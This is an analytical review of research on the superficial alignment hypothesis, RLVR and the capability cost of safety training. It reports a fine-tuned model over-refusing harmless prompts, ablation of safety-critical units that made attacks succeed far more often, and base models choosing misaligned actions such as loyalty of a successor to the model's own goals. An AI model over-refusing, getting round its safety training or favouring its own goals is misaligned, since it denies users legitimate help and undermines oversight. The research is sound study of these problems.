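Raghavendra and colleagues took "superficial" to mean that a few examples suffice, and Chen and colleagues took it to mean that only the output layer has to change. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, ICML 2026) proposed measuring information instead. The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, where the information in an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

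In their definition, a task *T* consists of a set of possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The task's complexity at performance δ is the length in bits of the shortest program *P* that scores at least δ:

$$C(T_\delta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P)\ge\delta\}$$

Solving 90% of school mathematics problems from scratch would presumably take a very long program, since it would have to understand English. The complexity falls if the program can also read the weights θ of a trained model, which do not count towards its length:

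$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P):\mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}$$

A model is (*b*, δ)-adaptable to a task if *C*(*T*_δ | θ) ≤ *b*, meaning that some program of at most *b* bits gets it to performance δ. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that many useful tasks are complex without a model, but a pretrained model is adaptable to them with a small *b* and a high δ. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use "adapting" rather than "aligning" to avoid confusion with AI safety.

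The definition puts the earlier arguments for the hypothesis on one scale. If a few examples are enough, the program can contain those examples and a script that fine-tunes the model on them. If changing a few parameters is enough, it can contain a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and attach it to the model. For a prompt like URIAL, the program stores the prompt and places it before every question. The researchers compressed the stored text with the model, so text that the model predicts well takes very few bits. They did not count Python and its libraries, which they treated as part of the machine.

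On GSM8K, the three base models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Much of the program was probably the script for running a prompt, which takes up 3,704 bits by itself. The remaining 80 or so bytes are too few to teach arithmetic, so the model must already have had the skill. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis on a test with right and wrong answers.

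Reaching a base model's best score required far longer programs. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits on GSM8K and 25 million on IFEval, a test of following instructions such as "do not use commas". SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score only at 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes.

These lengths are upper bounds, because no procedure can compute task complexity in general and a shorter program may always exist. The 6.2-gigabyte figure is probably a very loose bound. It is about the size of all SmolLM3's weights at 16 bits each, which suggests that the program stored a retrained copy of the model. The researchers had trained that copy on a dataset of about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that contained the data and repeated the training should reach the same score at about a thousandth of the length.

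Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared base models with their post-trained versions. SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. For the post-trained models, lengthening the program beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. After post-training, a short prompt was enough for strong performance, as the hypothesis would predict. But the best scores were also more than 20 points higher than any the researchers could get from the base model, even by retraining all of its weights on their task data.

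Part of that gain may come from practice on the tests. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that both models' post-training data included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. Some of the gain may also come from training that preceded post-training. For most of their experiments, they took base models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, and SmolLM3 then trained on another 3.2 trillion tokens before post-training.

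### The replies to the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that retraining the output layer, which has about 131 million weights in Llama-2-7B, is an inefficient way to adapt a model. When they applied the method to Olmo3-7B, it gave longer programs and lower accuracy than the alternatives. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if the final layer can access it. This is convincing, because where a model changes is a poor guide to how much it has learned. But Chen and colleagues are still right that restyling a model's final choice of tokens does not fix its arithmetic.

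In their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, they concede more. Since the definition includes the performance level δ, a task can require a short program to do fairly well and a much longer one to do very well, so slow improvement with more data is no longer an objection. With a 151-kilobyte program, Olmo3-32B scored 78.4% on GSM8K, and much longer programs hardly improved the score. But Zhou and colleagues had claimed that alignment teaches a format, and the new definition doesn't mention format. Although 151 kilobytes is a small amount of information, it is enough plain text for a 25,000-word manual of mathematical methods, which would contain much more than a style.

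The definition also sets no threshold for a "short" program or a "high" score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to choose one, so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score. That is honest, but the lack of thresholds and the word "many" together make the hypothesis very hard to refute. The 2026 version is weaker than the LIMA paper's claim and better supported.

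### Reasoning from a thousand examples

In early 2025 two groups repeated the LIMA experiment with competition mathematics. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with long worked solutions written by Google's Gemini, and the model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when they added the word "Wait" to the model's reasoning to keep it from finishing early. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 800 examples and raised the score from 16.5% to 63.3%. The same model fine-tuned on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions scored only 6.5%.

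The choice of examples mattered a lot. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored about 30 points lower on AIME when they picked its 1,000 training examples at random instead of selecting them, while training on the full pool of 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the selected 1,000. Their grader marked only 53.6% of the selected solutions correct, so the model was evidently learning to work at length and check itself, and was learning very little mathematics. Ye and colleagues selected for these habits, scoring solutions by their length and by how often they used words like "check" and "perhaps".

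The starting model for s1 had already been through Qwen's own post-training, and neither experiment can separate the effect of that training from the effect of pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) therefore goes a little too far when it takes the s1 result to reveal that reasoning is latent in pretrained weights. Performance also had not reached its limit, since a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%.

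### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Developers of reasoning models rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained this way can solve problems that its base model cannot. They measured this with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

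Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RLVR changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. Given 256 attempts, however, the base model would almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model would solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained versions could. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, however, raised the score at every *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that current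 RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones.

With so many attempts, a model could reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern also held in programming, where guessing will not pass the tests. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and concludes that RLVR promotes correct reasoning.

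Later work supports the finding that models lose some solutions after RLVR. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that more questions lost a verified solution after training than gained one. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model solves only occasionally.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why the gains are so few. In a common form of RLVR, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The training then strengthens or weakens each attempt in proportion to its advantage:

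$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r+\epsilon}$$

Here *r̄* is the group's average reward, σ its standard deviation, and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

Cai and colleagues worked around this by giving the model a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the edge of its ability, running RLVR, and repeating the cycle three times. On average across five models, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8. The gain shows that a few dozen examples can move the boundary that Yue and colleagues described, but it does not show that reinforcement learning finds new methods unaided, since the solutions came from a teacher.

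*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model might also gain abilities by combining skills it already has. If training raised a model's success rate at each of ten steps from 30% to 90%, its chance of completing all ten would rise from about six in a million to 35%, which is effectively a new ability.

Controlled experiments have produced conflicting results on how readily this happens. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately through reinforcement learning mostly failed at problems that required both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain problems from two parts to between three and five, but only if fine-tuning had first shown it some two-part chains. It notes that this conflicts with an earlier study, in which reinforcement learning taught a model that had only the separate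 skills to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training directly on combined tasks, because this also improves the single skills, while training on single skills may not be enough to teach the combination.

Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to current methods, and the largest models they tested had 32 billion parameters. Their results do not establish a limit on what longer training of larger models can do. Pass@*k* is also a lenient test of ability, since one correct answer in 256 is of little use to someone who cannot tell which one is correct.

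Task complexity does not settle the dispute either, because it measures information but not computation. A program that reproduces an RLVR run needs to contain only the problems, their answers and the training script, since the model writes its own solutions. The program could be short even if it took months to run. Similarly, the rules of Go and a learning algorithm fit into a short program that, if run for long enough, will play better than any human. Under the 2026 definition, a base model could therefore count as easily adaptable to a task it can learn only through an enormous amount of practice.

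## 2025 and 2026: what the hypothesis predicts about capability costs, and what was measured

The 2026 definition measures how much information it takes to adapt a base model to a task. It does not measure how adaptation affects the model's other abilities, which is what the size of the alignment tax depends on. If pretraining supplies the capabilities and alignment training only selects a format for using them, alignment training need not damage them, and the tax should be small. But researchers have measured large losses after safety training, in one case 39 points on a set of reasoning tests. They have also found that much of the loss is avoidable.

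### Why a superficial change can still be costly

Removing a prompt such as URIAL restores the original base model with all its capabilities. At least one way of producing an assistant therefore causes no permanent loss of capability, as the hypothesis would suggest.

Fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model uses for many tasks, and it adjusts them only to make the example responses more probable. If the training data include no algebra, a change that produces polite refusals but ruins the model's algebra fits the examples as well as one that leaves its algebra intact. The hypothesis implies that some change would produce the desired responses without harming the model's other abilities, but not that fine-tuning will arrive at that change.

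A small change can also make a model much less useful. "Refuse every question" is a very short rule, and a model that followed it would be useless. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a model toward this rule by fine-tuning it on ten examples from the safety dataset STAR-1. The model was s1.1-7B, a small model that reasons at length before answering. Its average score on three safety tests rose from 38.3% to 98.2%, but it also went from refusing none of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in XSTest to refusing about 70% of them.

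The model answered 43.8% of the XSTest prompts after training on ten examples from another dataset, R1-ACT, and 81.2% after training on all 959. The ten examples were all harmful requests, while the full set also teaches the model to assess whether a request is harmful. Ten examples were enough to teach the model to refuse, but it needed more varied data to learn when to refuse.

### What counts as a loss

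Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a model's benchmark score before alignment training minus its score afterwards:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{tax}}=\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{before}})-\Phi(\theta_{\mathrm{after}})$$

Here Φ is the score on the chosen benchmarks and θ stands for the model's weights. A negative result means the model improved. The result depends on the starting model, the prompts in the benchmark and the level of safety the training reaches.

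Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Tax* how much the starting model matters. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a version of the s1 reasoning model, separately on two datasets of 1,000 safety examples. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long reasoning. The table also includes the Qwen chat model from which s1.1-32B was made. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful questions that drew a harmful answer. All figures are percentages.

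| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

Relative to s1.1-32B, the tax is 30.9 points for DirectRefusal and 7.1 for SafeChain. Relative to Qwen-32B-Instruct, the DirectRefusal model scores only 8.3 points lower, and the SafeChain model scores nearly 16 points higher. The comparison with s1.1-32B isolates the effect of safety training. But Qwen-32B-Instruct is already post-trained, so none of these figures is a tax relative to a base model.

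Training on SafeChain reduced capability less partly because it improved safety less. The resulting model still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of the questions, nearly twice the Qwen model's share. Canale's fixed safety target is meant to prevent such unequal comparisons. Training can also reduce capability without improving safety. When Huang and colleagues trained the LIMO model on SafeChain, its GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

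### Erased or hidden capabilities

A lower score can mean that training erased a capability or that the model no longer shows it when asked in the usual way. Some large early losses seem to be of the second kind. Lin and colleagues cite 2023 experiments by Wang and colleagues, who fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on various instruction datasets. One dataset lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 42.5 to 30.3. Another lowered its score on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, from 36.9 to 2.8. Many BBH tasks offer a fixed list of answers, so random guessing would score above 2.8, and the model had probably stopped answering in the expected form.

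In an example from Lin and colleagues, the tuned Mistral-7B answered no when asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, while the base model with URIAL correctly mentioned Meta. They took this as a sign of forgetting, but one wrong answer cannot show that the fact is gone from the weights.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use "spurious forgetting" to mean a drop in performance without a loss of knowledge. In controlled experiments on synthetic data, they found that the first few steps of training on a new task can disrupt how a model applies its knowledge to an old one. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that spurious forgetting can be detected by checking whether a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples restores the capability.

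*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was correct. With no examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama-3-70B solved 90.8% of the GSM8K problems, and the tuned version scored 32.7 points lower. With eight worked examples, the base version scored 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. The gap for Kimi-K2, a model with a trillion parameters, similarly shrank from 31.2 points to about 2.

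The comparison favours the base models because the two groups used different decoding methods. The base models' answers were generated greedily from several different first tokens, while the tuned models' answers were sampled at random. Part of the 32.7 points may therefore have nothing to do with training. Still, a few examples restored most of the score, as they had for InstructGPT on DROP, so the tuned version must have had most of the missing ability already. The choice of grader also affects the measured gap. On another mathematics test, the tuned Qwen3-14B trailed its base model by 10.8 points under one automatic grader and by 0.8 under another.

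Some of the losses in *Safety Tax* could reflect abilities that the model still has but no longer uses by default. DirectRefusal trains the model on 1,000 examples of very brief reasoning, and a model that has learned to think briefly about everything will do badly on competition mathematics even if it has forgotten none. Benchmark scores alone can't show whether an ability is lost or just unused. The distinction matters less to users, since most of them will never see a capability that only a special prompt brings out.

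### Safety data in the model's own words

Huang and colleagues found that training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of one of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, by only one point. Because the SafeChain examples came from a related DeepSeek model, the researchers conjectured that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model would write anyway.

Xie and colleagues tested this by having the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. The table shows s1.1-7B's average scores on four reasoning benchmarks and three safety tests. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety.

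| Dataset | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | Safety, original data | Safety, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting removed about three quarters of the loss from DirectRefusal, more than half of that from R1-ACT and a fifth of that from STAR-1. The model learned to refuse in every case, which suggests that much of the loss came from learning to write in an unfamiliar format. This counts against the argument that alignment is harmless because it only teaches a format. Familiar wording may not fully explain the improvement, though, since rewriting also replaced DirectRefusal's single fixed piece of reasoning with more varied text.

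Xie and colleagues also froze the model and trained only a small adapter on the rewritten DirectRefusal data. Average reasoning accuracy was 59.2%, slightly above its starting level, and the safety average reached 98.7%. This is good evidence that the model can be made safer with almost no loss of reasoning accuracy, at least on these benchmarks, and that ordinary fine-tuning had missed the change that does so. Neither average measures whether the model refuses harmless questions that look dangerous. With the original data, the adapter left the safety average unchanged at 38.3%, so that training run had evidently done almost nothing.

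### A geometric account

Young (2026), in *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?*, tries to work out mathematically when a tax is avoidable. A model represents a text internally as a list of *d* numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of *d* dimensions. Young assumes that becoming safer means moving this point in a direction *v*, that getting better at a task means moving it in a direction *c*, and that training can move it by at most a distance *B*. If α is the angle between the two directions, the tax rate τ and the largest safety gain that leaves the task unaffected are

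$$\tau=\cos^2\alpha,\qquad \Delta S_{\mathrm{free}}=B\sqrt{1-\tau}$$

Suppose the angle is 120°, so that safety and the task partly conflict. Moving straight towards safety gains *B* units of safety and loses *B*/2 units of capability. The tax rate is 0.25, so training could avoid the capability loss completely and still gain 0.87*B* units of safety, 13% less than by moving straight towards safety.

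Young reads a tax rate of 1 as meaning that any gain in safety reduces capability, but squaring the cosine removes its sign. At 60° the tax rate is also 0.25, yet moving towards safety would improve performance on the task. The rate measures how closely safety and a capability are linked, but not whether improving safety helps or harms that capability.

For a model with many capabilities, Young splits the tax into two parts. One is irreducible because the tasks overlap. Persuasive writing and manipulation, for instance, both depend on modelling what a reader believes. The other arises because the model must fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions, *d*, so some overlap by accident. For *m* unrelated capabilities, this second part is roughly *m*/*d*. With 100 such capabilities, it would be about 2.4% in a model with 4,096 dimensions and 0.6% in one with 16,384. It would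 not shrink if *m* grew as fast as *d*.

Young predicts that the tax on arithmetic and translation will fall as models grow, while the tax on chemistry and persuasive writing will level off. The paper contains no experiments to test these predictions. The theory also applies only to small changes and average inputs, and it takes the safety direction as given, although Young considers choosing that direction the harder problem. Young suggests that reasoning suffers in *Safety Tax* because it lies close to safety in this space. But Xie and colleagues removed much of a similar loss by rewording the data, so most of the loss in *Safety Tax* was probably reducible.

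Sun, Zhang and colleagues apply the same geometry to the training process. They estimate which changes to the weights affect general abilities, using a few hundred ordinary examples, and collect these directions in a matrix *U*. From each safety update *g* they then subtract the part that lies along those directions:

$$\tilde g = g-UU^{\top}g$$

The method was tested on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the model had been trained on safety data, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

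| Test | Before | After ordinary safety training | After training with the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 67.3 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 71.1 | 69.0 | 70.0 |
| StrongREJECT (safety) | 56.6 | 99.9 | 94.5 |
| WildChat (safety) | 15.8 | 59.4 | 45.8 |

Ordinary safety training lowered the MMLU score by 2 points and the IFEval score by 24. The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict roughly this pattern, since IFEval largely tests whether a model keeps to a requested form. The subtraction recovered more than half of the IFEval loss, but both safety scores in the table were lower than with ordinary training, so part of the recovery came from weaker alignment.

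*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for reinforcement learning, correcting the safety update only when it conflicts with the reasoning update. It reports better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. The models were also trained on mathematics and coding in the same run, so a stable score could combine a loss from safety training with a gain from the other training.

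### Whether cheap safety is thin safety

*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (Li and Kim, 2024) applies the idea of superficial alignment to safety alone. It argues that a model able to carry out a harmful request must already have the necessary knowledge and reasoning, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and give it a few standard refusals. This claim is easier to test than the general hypothesis because there is no doubt that the model has the knowledge.

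Li and Kim predicted that this choice would depend on a small part of the network, and looked for that part by removing neurons and input channels. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the 1.3% of units most specific to safety raised the average success rate of attacks from 10% to 66%, while average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. The 2026 ICLR version of *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* calls these safety-critical units. The result shows that refusals depend on these units, but not that the units are enough to produce refusals. About 71% of the model's units contributed to both safety and general ability.

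Li and Kim propose lowering the tax by confining alignment training to the roughly 20% of units that a pretrained model hardly uses, which they call an "alignment budget". They tested this on LLaMA-7B with the Alpaca instruction data. The restricted training raised GSM8K accuracy from 9.2% to 13.4%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it to 8.8%. But a drop of 0.4 points is within sampling error on a test of 1,319 problems, so there was hardly any tax to remove. The restricted training also gained only 1.5 points on MMLU, compared with 5.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. The experiment supports the idea that a model can learn to be an assistant using these units, but it didn't use safety data, so whether a model can learn safety that way is still open.

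If safety amounts to one simple choice, adding it may barely reduce a model's capabilities because the change is shallow. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response, which leaves the model's safety fragile. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that switching off the attention heads most important for reasoning made the model much worse at reasoning but had almost no effect on refusals. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that changing only the output layer can stop many harmful answers.

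The same independence would explain both why safety training reduces capability only slightly and why the resulting safety is fragile. If refusing does not rely on reasoning, a model can learn to refuse without disturbing its reasoning, but it then makes little use of that reasoning to recognise dangers unlike its training examples. Superficial safety training does not always preserve capability, however. The DirectRefusal dataset taught a stock refusal after a fixed piece of reasoning, and it reduced capability more than any other dataset that Huang, Xie and their colleagues tested. Not all safety is necessarily superficial, either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, cautions that finding refusal in a few components of particular models does not show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

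### Alignment during pretraining

All these methods add safety after pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, changed the pretraining data instead. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. They gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own.

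The base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time without the extra documents and 9% of the time with them. The researchers had written the documents around those same scenarios, which makes the result less surprising. But the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of scenarios that had no matching documents. The difference remained after identical post-training, when the rates were 34% and 9% with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

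The average score on seven capability benchmarks fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%, depending on when the documents entered the training. When they were present throughout, accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%, while the IFEval score stayed at 62%. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training lowered the average score by about 2 points and kept most of the benefit. Pretraining was too expensive to repeat with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

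The result suggests that pretraining supplies some of a model's dispositions as well as its knowledge, an even larger role than Zhou and colleagues had claimed. But it is hard to reconcile with the part of the superficial alignment hypothesis that treats alignment as learning an answer format, because a modest amount of well-chosen text changed the models' preference for the aligned action, which is more than a format. The models were too weak to work as agents, so the scenarios show only which of two written actions a model selects, and it could act differently in a real task.
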